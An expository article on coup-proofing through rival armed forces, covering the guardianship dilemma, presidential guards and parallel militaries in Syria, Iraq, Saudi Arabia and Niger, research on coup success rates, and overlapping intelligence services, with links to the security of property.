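# Coup-proofing through rival armed forces and its effect on the security of property

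## Coups, divided armed forces and secure property

A coup is an illegal, open attempt by people inside the state, usually soldiers, to seize executive power. Coup-proofing is everything a ruler does to keep soldiers from attempting a coup or succeeding in one. One of the most common methods is to divide armed power among several forces. The ruler keeps a presidential guard, a militarized police, several intelligence services and perhaps a party militia alongside the army, so that no one commander can take the capital alone. Rulers fund these forces partly from oil or foreign aid and partly with money from people who own land, firms and financial claims, so coup-proofing affects the security of property.

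### Coups and how researchers count them

People use the word "coup" loosely. Powell and Thyne, in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, merged 14 earlier lists of coups and found that they included mutinies, civil wars and assassination attempts. Under their narrower definition, the plotters must belong to the state, the target must be the chief executive, and the attempt must be both illegal and visible. The Nepalese police who revolted against their officers over poor food rations were mutineers, since they never challenged the prime minister. The removal of Idi Amin from power in Uganda in 1979 was not a coup, because the Tanzanian army carried it out. The overthrow of Iran's Mohammad Mosaddeq in 1953 counts because Iranians carried it out, with CIA backing. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumors, partly because governments have reason to invent them as an excuse for repression.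 They call a coup successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a cut-off they admit is somewhat arbitrary. The 1991 Soviet coup counts as a failure because the plotters deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, records 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Excluding the conspiracies, roughly half of the attempts succeeded. Coups remain a threat. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* counted 11 successful military takeovers and five failed ones in Africa between 2020 and December 2025.

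### Guards and the guardianship dilemma

A ruler can protect himself from his army by keeping it weak, but then a rebellion or an invasion might overthrow him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, because a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that the dilemma is less severe than it seems. Soldiers who overthrow a government still have to defeat its enemies, so a strong external threat can make them more loyal. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) adds that an army can also betray a ruler by standing aside while a popular uprising or a rebellion brings him down. The original dilemma still holds for a ruler who faces neither a strong foreign enemy nor a popular uprising.

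Counterbalancing is coup-proofing by dividing armed power among forces with separate chains of command. A counterweight is a force outside the army's command that can resist a coup. Erica De Bruin, a political scientist who studies counterbalancing, said in an interview with Hamilton College, where she teaches, that a counterweight must report to the regime separately from the army, for instance through the interior ministry or directly to the president, and must have access to the places that plotters need to seize. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* describes cases from her book that include the creation of a presidential guard in Ghana, a popular militia in Mali, and paramilitary police in Sierra Leone and Cuba.

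In late August 2026, mutinous soldiers attacked the presidential palace and an air base in Niamey, Niger's capital. Ehigiator (2026), in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup*, cites security and diplomatic sources who said that the presidential guard pushed the soldiers back from the palace and retook the base with Russian help. This outcome is consistent with De Bruin (2018), who found in *Preventing Coups d’état* that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. However, *The Myth of Coup-proofing* maintains that the general risk of a coup stays high even under rulers who last.

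A counterweight does not remove the dilemma, because the new force is itself armed and close to the palace. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) gives the example of Syria. Hafez al-Asad, who took power in 1970 after two decades of coups, set up the Defense Companies to guard key sites in and around Damascus and put his brother Rifaat in command. By early 1984 they had four brigades, the largest group of forces in the city, and Asad, who had been gravely ill, suspected that Rifaat meant to succeed him. Asad survived because he had other counterweights. He brought in the Special Forces and parts of an armored division to reinforce the Republican Guard. The standoff lasted more than a month. Rifaat finally ordered his men into Damascus in force, but then gave way at a meeting with his brother.

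### Five elements of coup-proofing

Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, wanted to know why coup attempts had become so rare in Syria and Iraq, which had once been among the most coup-prone states on earth. He found five elements in both countries and in Saudi Arabia:

1. special loyalties, meaning that relatives, tribesmen or co-religionists of the ruler hold the posts that matter in a coup;
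2. a parallel military;
3. several security agencies with overlapping duties, which watch the army and one another;
4. technical skill in the regular army;
5. the money to pay for all this.

Quinlivan uses Syria to show how few security personnel a ruler's loyal kin can supply. Alawites, the Asads' religious minority, made up 12 percent of the population, and men aged 20 to 39 made up 11.4 percent. If every Alawite man of that age joined the security forces, there would be 13.7 of them per 1,000 Syrians. The United States has slightly more than 2 police officers per 1,000 people, and a conflict like the one in Northern Ireland might require 20. A minority of that size can therefore police a country if nearly all its men take part, but it cannot fill a large army. A single division needs about 10,000 junior soldiers. With Iraq's age structure, a community would need more than 70,000 people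 to supply them, even if every man of the relevant age served. Saddam Hussein's own tribe made up 0.1 percent of Iraqis. A ruler who wants a large army therefore has to recruit people he does not fully trust, and then he needs something to counterbalance them.

That something is the parallel military, a counterweight with the organization and heavy weapons of an army. It does not have to beat the regular army in a civil war. It has to be large enough, loyal enough and near enough to fight disloyal units around the capital, and Quinlivan thinks it needs the army's kind of equipment so that regular officers will reckon with it. This is a stricter standard than De Bruin's, since she counts militarized police and militias as counterweights too. Quinlivan gives the ground forces of the three states as they stood in the late 1990s:

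| Country | Regular army | Parallel forces |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 3 armored, 5 mechanized and 1 airborne brigade | National Guard: 3 mechanized and 5 infantry brigades; Royal Guard: 1 regiment |
| Iraq | 3 armored, 3 mechanized and 12 infantry divisions | Republican Guard: 2 armored, 3 mechanized and 1 infantry division; Special Republican Guard: 4 brigades; Special Forces: 2 brigades |
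| Syria | 6 armored and 3 mechanized divisions | Republican Guard: 1 division; Special Forces: 1 division |

A rival force's location matters as much as its size. The Saudi government put its regular army in purpose-built military cities near the borders and placed key National Guard garrisons between those troops and the capital.

The case for having several security agencies rests on an attempted coup in Iraq. In June 1973 the head of the country's only security service almost seized power, and the regime created more agencies afterwards.

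Quinlivan argues that technical skill belongs on the list, even though it should make officers more dangerous, because training teaches them how much force an operation requires. A skilled officer who sees parallel units around the palace assumes that he may have to defeat them and concludes that he needs several times their strength. He must then recruit more units, and each added conspirator gives the security services more messages to intercept. An amateur might attempt the coup without calculating the force he needs. The argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about how officers think, and Quinlivan does not test it against a record of plots that officers gave up.

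Rulers use money to reward supporters as well as to buy tanks. Saudi Arabia and Iraq had oil to pay for this. Syria had much less, so the regime also rewarded key supporters with import licenses and tolerated smuggling to and from Lebanon, from which security officials profited. Economists call such income a rent, meaning income above what a person or organization could earn elsewhere, which comes with position or power. Soldiers can also receive rents as part of their pay. After the showdown of 1984, Asad turned the core of the Defense Companies into an ordinary army division and removed the soldiers' rent by cutting their pay to the army's rate.

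### How common divided forces are

Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria went further than most states in setting up rival armed forces. To see how widespread the practice is, De Bruin (2021) assembled the State Security Forces dataset in *Mapping coercive institutions*. The dataset covers 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010, an average of three or four per country, though not necessarily all at the same time. It records who commands and staffs each force, how it is equipped and where it is deployed. It also gives the number of forces and potential counterweights in each state.

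A count of potential counterweights overstates how many rulers are counterbalancing, because many armed organizations exist for other reasons. The chain of command is a better guide. Writing about data with the same coverage, De Bruin (2020), in *Trends in Militarized Policing*, reports that more than 75 percent of the countries had some form of militarized police in 2010, and that more than 60 percent of democracies had at least one such force at the national level across the whole period. Probably few of those democracies feared a coup. Many militarized units are riot squads inside a civilian police force. Others are gendarmeries, which often sit under the defense ministry, the wrong place for a force meant to stop the army. Foreign aid also accounts for some of the growth. In the 1960s and early 1970s, an American program trained and equipped police in 52 countries.

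### Two threats to owners

*Secure Property as a Bottom-Up Process* (Markus 2012) defines property rights as a bundle of rights to use and manage an asset, to draw income from it, and to transfer either of these rights to someone else. Property security is how confident owners can be that neither the ruler nor armed agents will take what they own. A retailer who has a valid lease but pays off the police every month has property rights on paper but little security.

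The economics of property has its own version of the guardianship dilemma. In *Property, Predation, and Protection*, Markus quotes the political scientist Barry Weingast as saying that a government strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to confiscate it. Confiscation ordered by a ruler or government is called expropriation, and foreign companies lost assets to it in 79 countries between 1960 and 1980.

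Predation occurs when armed or official agents take property for themselves, through bribes, extortion, forced partnership or looting. Markus gives small, local examples, such as a policeman who harasses shopkeepers for bribes or an official who tells a firm to hire his relative or lose its license. His 2012 article uses "expropriation" and "predation" interchangeably, while his later book separates takings by the ruler from takings by the ruler's agents. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A constitution or parliament may restrain a ruler, but a ruler cannot make promises on behalf of officials he does not control. After the Orange Revolution of 2004, President Viktor Yushchenko of Ukraine issued several decrees that committed the state to secure property rights, but new local administrations kept seizing property. Markus writes mainly about bureaucrats, police and courts,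 and his account may or may not apply to presidential guards and militias. A guard with tanks is presumably harder to discipline than a licensing official.

Owners also differ in the kind of protection they have. Impersonal rights hold for anyone with a valid title, while selective protection covers only owners with ties to someone powerful. Markus notes that a state may enforce property rights for particular industries or elites in return for rents or political support. A London lawsuit between two Russian tycoons shows how such protection can lapse. Boris Berezovsky claimed that Roman Abramovich had forced him to sell assets below their value. Abramovich replied that Berezovsky had never owned them, and that the payments between them had been for political protection, which Berezovsky could no longer provide once Vladimir Putin came to power and he lost his standing with the Kremlin.

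### From fear of a coup to someone's property

A ruler who fears a coup divides his forces. Each force must then receive enough to stay loyal, at least as long as it consists of people rather than machines that AI systems operate. These payments come at the expense of someone's property, whether through taxes, licenses that shut out competitors, or soldiers taking what they want.

Any link in this chain can fail. France has a gendarmerie for reasons that have little to do with coups. Oil can pay for a guard without the regime taking anything from domestic firms, and Quinlivan observes that oil revenue largely freed the Saudi and Iraqi states from the need to raise money at home. Other Arab governments subsidized Syria as a frontline state against Israel. Where a regime pays in import licenses, rival importers and their customers bear the cost, and they may never connect it with the armed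 forces.

Researchers have seldom tested the whole sequence, and the two fields it spans start from opposite assumptions. Scholars of coups assume that a ruler cannot rely on his own armed men. Much of the work on property, as Markus complains, assumes that he can discipline them, and so models only the ruler as a threat. The evidence therefore has to be taken one step at a time: whether a second force stops a coup, how much it weakens the state in war, how much its members must be paid, and what property owners lose. Even if each step holds somewhere, they may not all hold in the same country.

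## How a second armed force stops a coup

Few soldiers take part in the opening of a coup. Some units move against the ruler, the broadcaster and perhaps a base or two, and everyone else under arms then has a few hours to join them, fight them or stay in barracks. The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026) reports that state media spoke of hundreds of disaffected soldiers in the failed coup in Niamey in August 2026. According to Ehigiator, they also held other troops hostage in a barracks, and state television went off the air for a little over an hour. A few hundred men cannot hold a capital against an army, so they win only if the army joins them, or at least does nothing, before the ruler's defenders can organize.

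### How officers choose a side

The political scientist Naunihal Singh examined coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000, and drew on hundreds of hours of interviews to reconstruct seven of them in Ghana. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* summarizes his argument. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing, rather than as a battle won by the stronger side or an election won by the more popular one. Even an officer who cares little for either the president or the plotters strongly wants to avoid being on the losing side, so he tries to guess what his colleagues will do while they try to guess what he will do.

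Plotters can exploit this by making success look inevitable. Singh calls the tactic "making a fact". Sutton (2016), reviewing Singh's book *Seizing Power*, explains it as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined the coup. Plotters want the radio station for this because a broadcast reaches every officer at once, and each knows that the others have heard it too. Singh also found that coups by high-ranking officers succeed more often, presumably because people believe a general who says he has the army's support.

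A little algebra makes the choice clearer. Suppose an officer puts the coup's chance of success at *p*. If he joins and it fails, he loses *L*, which may be his life. If it succeeds, he is better off by *W* for having joined it than for having opposed it. Joining pays when *pW* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *W*).

With *L* at 6 and *W* at 4, the officer joins once he thinks the coup has a better than 60 percent chance of success. A broadcast that raises his estimate from 50 to 70 percent brings his unit over to the plotters without a fight. The formula leaves out the option of waiting, but waiting is also a risk. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, models coups as a problem of coordination among elites and argues that winners purge losers, so an undecided officer does better to move early than to wait for others to decide the outcome.

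The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* challenges Singh's theory by pointing out that several coups, including the 2016 attempt in Turkey, failed even though the plotters controlled national broadcasting. Sutton thinks higher-ranking plotters may succeed more often simply because generals command more firepower than captains. He also notes that the theory requires officers on both sides to put avoiding bloodshed within the military ahead of their own interests and beliefs. A ruler who sets up a counterweight wants armed men who will not make avoiding bloodshed their priority.

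### Coordination and resistance

A counterweight could stop a coup by making it harder for plotters to arrange support beforehand. Commanders in a single army meet regularly without arousing suspicion, but the head of a guard that answers to the president seldom has a reason to meet the head of an armored division that answers to the defense ministry. De Bruin writes in her 2020 book that plotters who can talk freely can take power "without visible movements of troops at all". Otherwise, they may have to announce the coup first and hope that the other force accepts it. Asking its commander for support in advance would also give him the chance to report them. This coordination mechanism keeps *p* low in the formula, because no one can assure a hesitant officer that the guard will support the coup.

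The resistance mechanism depends on what happens to the guard after a successful coup. Over time, a guard or militia develops interests separate from the army's. New military rulers have good reason to disband it, since the ousted leader might use it to start a rebellion, and they can later break any promise to keep it. De Bruin treats this as a commitment problem. A guardsman who expects to lose his place under the new regime whichever side he takes gains nothing by joining the winners. His *W* is zero, so *L*/(*L* + *W*) is one, and he would join only a coup that was certain to succeed. When he starts shooting, other officers hear it and lower their estimates of *p*.

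Some forces would face worse than disbandment if the ruler fell. Quinlivan observes that members of Saddam Hussein's security services had taken part in so many of the regime's crimes that they could not simply change sides in a coup. They and the population feared each other, which kept them loyal to the ruler more reliably than pay could.

De Bruin compared the two mechanisms in case studies of 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed. They include attempts against Daniel arap Moi in Kenya, King Hassan II in Morocco and Manuel Noriega in Panama. According to The Strategy Bridge, she found that the commitment problem, including the threat of resistance, played a role much more often than trouble with coordination. Her cases could understate coordination trouble because they exclude plots that officers dropped when they could not reach the commander of the guard. But if that happened often, rulers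 with counterweights would face fewer coup attempts, and De Bruin's statistics, discussed below, show no sign that they do.

If the difficulty of coordinating were the main obstacle to a coup, a ruler would only need to split his army into pieces with separate commanders. But resisting a coup takes armed men who are in the right place and would lose something if it succeeded.

### What the second force needs

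De Bruin sets two conditions for a counterweight. It must have a separate command and access to the places that plotters have to seize. Access depends largely on distance. In Capozza's model, an actor's weight in a coup comes from arms, command and proximity, and greater numbers alone add nothing. A loyal division on the frontier may be too far away to help before the coup is decided.

Iraq's rulers kept part of the Republican Guard in or near Baghdad even in wartime. In the autumn of 1980 they sent the Guard, then a single large brigade, to help take the Iranian city of Khorramshahr, but as the brigade entered the war, one unit returned to Baghdad to protect the regime. The Guard's Baghdad Division seems to have stayed in or around the capital throughout the ground fighting of 1991. In Saudi Arabia, the National Guard recruits from the tribes that stood by the kingdom's founder, Ibn Saud,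 when some of his own warriors revolted in 1929. Its main bases are in tribal country, from which it could retake the cities Ibn Saud once conquered if the regime lost them.

A force at the palace can also make it harder for plotters to capture the leader, as manuals for plotters tell them to do. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, tested this advice with data on what happened to leaders during coups from 1950 to 2017. Coups were more likely to succeed when the plotters caught the leader, and plotters were less likely to catch a leader who had a presidential guard. A leader who is still free can telephone commanders and appear on television, which makes it hard for anyone to claim that he has already been overthrown.

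Quinlivan says the force also needs heavy weapons and the belief that it can face the regular army. In Syria, Rifaat al-Asad's Defense Companies had first call on new T-72 tanks and surface-to-air missiles, while the armored units facing Israel received older T-62s handed down from divisions further back. The belief matters because guards who expect to lose can surrender or go home, and the plotters will then have made the coup look like an accomplished fact. Quinlivan doubts that police can counter an army. The sociologist Morris Janowitz had predicted that paramilitary police might do so, but Quinlivan replies that this has not happened where the army has heavy weapons. De Bruin is more hopeful about police, as her results by type of force will show.

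### The supply of trusted men

The number of people the ruler trusts limits how large such a force can grow. The table extends Quinlivan's arithmetic for the Alawites to three other groups, using his figures and assuming that each group has the same age structure as its country. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Group | Share of population | Men aged 20–39 as share of population | Men aged 20–39 per 1,000 people in the country |
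|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Saud family, Saudi Arabia | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.3 |
| Saddam Hussein's tribe, Iraq | 0.1% | 13.9% | 0.1 |
| Alawites, Syria | 12% | 11.4% | 13.7 |
| Sunni Arabs, Iraq | 20% | 13.9% | 27.8 |

A conflict like Northern Ireland's might require 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants. The Alawites could not supply that many, and including men in their forties raises their figure only to 18.4. With Syria's age structure, a community would have to make up about 17.5 percent of the population for its younger men to reach 20 per 1,000, and all of those men would have to serve, leaving none to farm, trade or staff the ministries.

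Guarding a capital takes far fewer men than policing a country, so a small community can supply a palace guard, but it may be too small to supply a force with wider duties. Iraq's Republican Guard entered the war with Iran in 1980 as one brigade, which Saddam Hussein had filled with party loyalists and, increasingly, men from his home town of Tikrit. By 1986 it had about seven brigades. In March 1987 he and his commanders, afraid that defensive fighting might lose them the war, reportedly decided to turn the Guard into an offensive force, and it grew to 28 brigades. Tikrit could not supply that many soldiers, so the Guard took competent officers from the army, drafted college students and recruited from a range of communities. It had to motivate these men with more than kinship.

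After the Gulf War, Saddam's regime picked reliable men from the surviving divisions to form the Special Republican Guard, whose task included protecting the leadership from the ordinary Republican Guard. The ordinary Guard had served as a counterweight to the army, but it had grown to include men Saddam did not trust.

### Damascus, 1984

Hafez al-Asad's standoff with his brother Rifaat shows several of these conditions together. Rifaat's four brigades, three of them armored, were based in Damascus. From the night of 26 February 1984, though, he shared the city with units the president had called in, including the Special Forces and the 3rd Armored Division. 'Ali Haydar, who commanded the Special Forces, had close ties to the president. The 3rd belonged to the regular army, but its leaders were so loyal to the president that people called it the "anti-coup" division.

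Neither side could now make its victory look already decided. Rifaat did not send his companies into the city in force until 30 March, and by then anyone in Syria with influence over soldiers had had a month to use it. The sheikhs of one Alawite sect, the Murshidiyya, were said to have told their followers to quit the Defense Companies. Those men had joined Rifaat's force through a shared religion, so their religious leaders could also pull them out. After Rifaat backed down, President Asad sent him and a planeload of other senior officers to Moscow in late May and had them wait there until further notice. The others came home, and Rifaat settled in comfortable exile in Geneva. Asad let some of the reservists in the Defense Companies go and moved others, probably the reliable Alawites, to the Special Forces and the Republican Guard.

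Quinlivan takes the episode as evidence that parallel forces can block a quick seizure of power, and Asad probably would not have lasted the month without them. But a conversation between the two brothers ended the standoff, so Asad's personal authority may have mattered as much as Haydar's troops.

### Do coups against divided forces fail more often?

De Bruin (2021) argues in *6+1 Questions* that many earlier studies looked only at rulers who had counterbalanced and stayed in power, which makes it impossible to know whether counterbalancing kept them there. She also included cases where counterbalancing failed. She compiled data on security forces in 110 countries from more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources, and used it to compare coups against rulers with counterweights and rulers without them.

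According to early figures in an article on Iraq, reposted by Strategic Study India (2014), about 40 percent of coups succeed on average, and paramilitary counterweights halve the risk of a successful coup. The success rate was 21 percent where there were three or more overlapping security forces, and 14 percent where ethnic or party ties bound the counterweights to the regime. These simple averages do not account for other differences between the countries. If they are roughly right, several forces protect a regime little better than a single counterweight does, and the loyalty of the men matters more than the number of organizations.

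De Bruin's 2018 article, which used fuller data, also found that coups succeeded less often against rulers who counterbalance. Army size probably does not explain the difference, because she found only weak correlations between military strength and either counterbalancing or coup success.

In the same data, however, De Bruin found no fewer coup attempts against rulers who counterbalanced, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. She attributes this to resentment among officers, who see a rival take their money and standing. Some of them act before the new force is ready to fight, which makes the first year the most dangerous.

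The risk of a coup attempt seems to depend on the type of force. When De Bruin split her data by type, new popular militias and new intelligence services were associated with a higher risk of an attempt in the next year, while new presidential guards and militarized police showed no significant relationship. Her case studies fit this pattern only in part. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba built paramilitary police and stayed in power, and Modibo Keita of Mali created a militia and fell to a coup in 1968. But Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana, who fell in 1966, had created a presidential guard. Four countries are too few to say why he was the exception.

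De Bruin herself raises the most serious doubt about the resentment explanation. Rulers who sense that a coup is coming are more likely to create a new force, and they are also more likely to face a coup with or without that force. The danger of a coup may therefore be the reason for the counterweight rather than its result. She says she cannot distinguish between the two explanations with her data.

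In *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, Kyzym (2025) asked how dictators manage to divide their forces when the army may retaliate, and proposed that they do it just after a coup has failed. He tested this with a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in counterbalancing in regimes that had survived a coup with the change over the same period in regimes that had not faced one. Survivors divided their forces more, and the effect was moderate but statistically significant. He illustrates it with Sierra Leone and Turkey. Officers' expectations of each other may explain the timing. In the model of *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, surviving a coup shows everyone that the regime is strong, so each officer expects the others to stay quiet and does the same, however unhappy he is. A ruler can use that lull to set up a guard.

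If Kyzym is right, De Bruin's main result may overstate how effective counterweights are. Some regimes have counterweights because they had already beaten a coup, and a regime that has won once may be better at winning for reasons unrelated to its guard. This probably does not explain the whole gap between 40 percent and 20 percent, since Kyzym's effect is moderate and many rulers divide their forces without surviving a coup first.

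In Capozza's model, plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging. The success rate therefore depends mainly on how much risk plotters accept and very little on the regime they attack, which is why, he argues, it stays near one half. On this view, a good guard should reduce the number of coup attempts without changing their success rate. De Bruin found the opposite on both counts. Officers may misjudge how hard a guard will fight, or the guard may anger them so much that they move at odds they would otherwise refuse. The second explanation would fit Capozza's reasoning as well as De Bruin's.

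Other researchers have measured counterbalancing differently, with different results. *Coup-Proofing: Latent Concept and Measurement* lists several of these studies. Jonathan Powell found in 2012 that the number of effective ground combat organizations had no significant relationship with coup attempts or their outcomes, but that paramilitary forces made both attempts and successes less likely. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) found that dividing the military makes coups less likely up to the point of two equally strong organizations, and more likely beyond it. Jerg Gutmann of the University of Hamburg, whose own work left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a defense against coups, praised De Bruin's data but wished she had run the older measures alongside her new one. That comparison would help show how much of the disagreement is about definitions.

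Quinlivan took his models of success from the Middle East, but the region's long-term record is less encouraging. Holger Albrecht's *The Myth of Coup-proofing* covers coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, a period in which their number fell. Albrecht grants that sophisticated coup-proofing ends runs of successive coups and gives rulers more time in power. Yet a ruler's risk of falling to a coup stayed constant over his longer time in office. Plotters struck either right after a change of ruler or when an aging ruler had become a lame duck, and they were more likely to succeed with the support of the central military leadership. The standoff in Damascus fits this pattern, since it began when Asad seemed to be dying.

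There is a fairly good case that a counterweight helps defeat a coup once it has begun. It rests on De Bruin's statistics, a believable account of why guardsmen fight, and Matthews's separate finding about captured leaders. Only Powell's result for paramilitary forces suggests that a counterweight keeps soldiers from attempting a coup. When a guard does fight, the coup is also more likely to become a civil war.

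### Coups by guards and elite units

A guard can also take power itself. According to ADF's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023), President Mahamadou Issoufou of Niger, which had had four coups since 1960, believed that an elite guard would protect him. The guard did protect him, and ACLED's *Fact Sheet* (2023) credits its commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, with defending the regime against numerous attempts to overthrow it. In 2021 his 700 men saved Issoufou's elected successor, Mohamed Bazoum, from a coup just before he took office, according to The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *An anatomy of the Niger coup*. Bazoum nevertheless shrank the guard, began to look into its budget and was reportedly about to replace Tchiani. On 26 July 2023 Tchiani and 350 of his men blockaded the palace with Bazoum inside.

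A statement on the presidency's Twitter account said that the army and the National Guard were ready to attack the presidential guard if its men did not back down (quoted in Janes 2023). Instead of defending the president, as rival forces are meant to do, commanders from across the security forces announced a coup on television that night. McCullough and Sandor (2024), in *Briefing*, argue that neither patronage nor a coordination game explains why an apparent mutiny won such broad support. In their account, the coup's leaders won over the ranks by promising to correct the government's failing strategy against the jihadist insurgency and remove French troops from the country. Soldiers who liked this message assumed that the others would too, and so had less reason to resist. That last step looks much like Singh's theory, but McCullough and Sandor also explain where the shared expectation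 came from, which the radio station alone would not have created.

Tchiani's guard staged its coup to protect its position, the same motive that De Bruin finds in guards that resist coups. It fought for President Bazoum while it would have lost that position if he fell, and turned on him when he became the threat to it. Abdourahmane Idrissa, a Nigerien researcher whom ADF cites, says that the guard was the only security force in direct contact with the president. Matthews's finding about captured leaders then favors the plotters, because guards who turn already hold the leader before anyone else knows that a coup is under way, and any rescue attempt risks killing him.

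Gabon had a coup a month later. Leadership, a Nigerian newspaper, described both as a new, less violent kind of coup, in which a president's most trusted allies remove him and his guards simply detain him.

Counterweights can still protect a ruler, but these coups show that he also needs other forces to check his guard. Asad had such forces in 1984, under commanders loyal to him, while Bazoum had them only in name. Three months before the coup, Bazoum had dismissed the army's chief of staff, General Salifou Mody, who later became the junta's defense minister. The guard itself had been "imposed" on Bazoum, in Idrissa's words.

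Benin's attempted coup of 7 December 2025 came from an elite combat unit rather than a counterweight. *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap* (Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes 2026) traces it to the Special Forces Group, which Benin had built up to fight jihadists in the north. Its members seized the national television station and tried to detain President Patrice Talon. When that failed, they took senior generals hostage, apparently to force negotiations. Loyal troops put the coup down within hours with the help of Nigerian airstrikes and the regional bloc ECOWAS. As in Turkey, holding the television station was not enough while the president remained free.

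Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes see the same pattern in Mali, Burkina Faso, Guinea and Niger. Governments and their foreign partners, including the United States, give training, equipment and prestige to a few units that do most of the fighting, while the regular army and the defense ministry stagnate. The favored soldiers come to regard themselves as the guarantors of the state. A ruler who never meant to guard himself against a coup can therefore end up in danger from one force that outclasses all the others, with no rival force to check it.

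In August 2026, Tchiani had to defend himself against the kind of soldiers he had once claimed to speak for. The attackers included frontline troops from the southwest, where Islamic State had inflicted heavy losses and supplies ran short, as The Conversation's *Niger’s failed coup is a warning to the Sahel’s military rulers* (2026) explains. Many were reportedly junior officers, whose odds of success were poor anyway by Singh's reckoning, so the guard may not deserve all the credit for defeating them. The Russian paramilitaries who helped the guard appeal to a ruler in Tchiani's position because foreign troops are unlikely to want the presidency for themselves. But they can leave, and an analyst interviewed in RFI's *Niger Coup Attempt* (2026) thought the attack had left the junta weaker and more dependent on Russia.

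## How rival intelligence services find plots

A guard can fight a coup only once it has begun, but intelligence services are supposed to find the plot earlier, when the ruler can still end it with a few arrests. Quinlivan points out that this job requires more than loyalty. A security service can bring down a regime by doing nothing, whereas an army threatens it mainly by acting against it. The ruler therefore has to know whether his services are really looking for plots, and cannot simply take their word for it.

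### The security chief's plot in Baghdad, 1973

According to the CIA's *Iraq Under Baath Rule, 1968–1976*, Iraq's director of public security, Nazim Kzar, seized the ministers of defense and the interior on 30 June 1973, the day President Ahmad Hasan al-Bakr was due back from Eastern Europe. An apparent plan to assassinate Bakr failed, and Kzar fled with his hostages toward the Iranian border. The defense minister died in the escape, the interior minister was wounded, and Kzar surrendered. The regime executed him and 35 others.

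Saddam Hussein, then Bakr's deputy, later explained the plot to party officials. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Saddam Hussein meeting the Revolutionary Command Council discussing the conspiracy* (1982) is a transcript of that meeting. It probably took place in 1973, since Saddam speaks of five years of revolution and the party had seized power in 1968. By his account, Kzar invited his victims separately, without their guards, to a site that supposedly made special supplies for the defense ministry, and arrested them in its cellar. Kzar meant to kill Bakr and Saddam at the airport, but Bakr's aircraft arrived late and a different service was guarding the airport and the road that day, which Saddam called an accident.

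Saddam's account names three services (Military Intelligence, Intelligence and Security), although Quinlivan describes Kzar as the only security chief and thinks this almost made up for his poor organization and lack of political support. The two services Kzar did not run had been reporting on him. Over about eight months he had denied a series of operations, including bombings in the north and the killing of Jews, but their reports indicated that his men were responsible. Saddam called in a major from Kzar's service. The major denied everything, and Saddam concluded that Kzar was training his officers to lie. Kzar had also set up a "Ninth Section", staffed partly with former convicts, without telling the interior minister.

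The leaders put Kzar's conduct on the agenda of the National Security Council but did not plan to dismiss him. They knew he was lying to them, but it did not occur to them that he might try to kill them. Saddam may have exaggerated his surprise. The CIA thought that Saddam might have engineered the coup himself or been its target. He used it to get rid of a rival in the party. But he had little reason to invent the other services, which he mentions only in passing.

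The regime added agencies after the plot and, according to Quinlivan, constantly reshuffled them. By the late 1990s one of them, the Military Security Service, had 5,000 men, enough to place agents in every formation of the armed forces and at every level of command.

### Several sellers and one buyer

Quinlivan compares rival intelligence services to sellers in a market, all offering security to a single demanding buyer. For them to compete, their remits must overlap. If one agency watched only the army and another only the universities, the ruler would still have a single source on each. In Syria, General Intelligence, Military Intelligence and Air Force Intelligence could each work at home and abroad, and the ruling party had its own security bureau. The services also need separate lines to the ruler, so that no chief can hold back another's report. Hafez al-Asad dealt with his subordinates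 mostly by calling them, and the only people allowed to call him were perhaps three or four security chiefs.

Services also watch one another. *Secret Police Organizations and State Repression* (Mehrl and Choulis, 2023) gives examples from the Soviet bloc. The KGB placed spies inside Soviet military intelligence, and officers of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, looked for disloyal men in the police and the army. The Stasi also had informants among its own staff.

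Suppose, using invented numbers, that each service has a 40 percent chance of finding a given plot and that the services search independently. With three services, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent. The ruler gains most when the plotter runs a service himself, as Kzar did. If that were the only service, the ruler would have no chance of hearing about the plot. With two others, the chance would be 64 percent.

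More services also produce more false alarms. If each has a 10 percent chance of reporting a plot that does not exist, three services will raise at least one false alarm 27 percent of the time, and a ruler who acts on any single report will arrest some innocent officers. He can wait until two services agree, which cuts false alarms to about 3 percent, but he then catches only 35 percent of real plots, fewer than a single service would. These figures apply only to independent services. Services that share informants or copy each other's reports add less.

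### Why services exaggerate and keep secrets

A service chief who keeps quiet about a plot takes a greater risk when a rival may report it, because he will then have to explain his silence. Saddam said that Muhammad Fadil, a senior party man, learned of the hostages from Kzar an hour and a half before the operation at the airport. Fadil told one other party leader, and neither warned Saddam or Bakr. Fadil's excuse was that he had expected Kzar to send a telegram.

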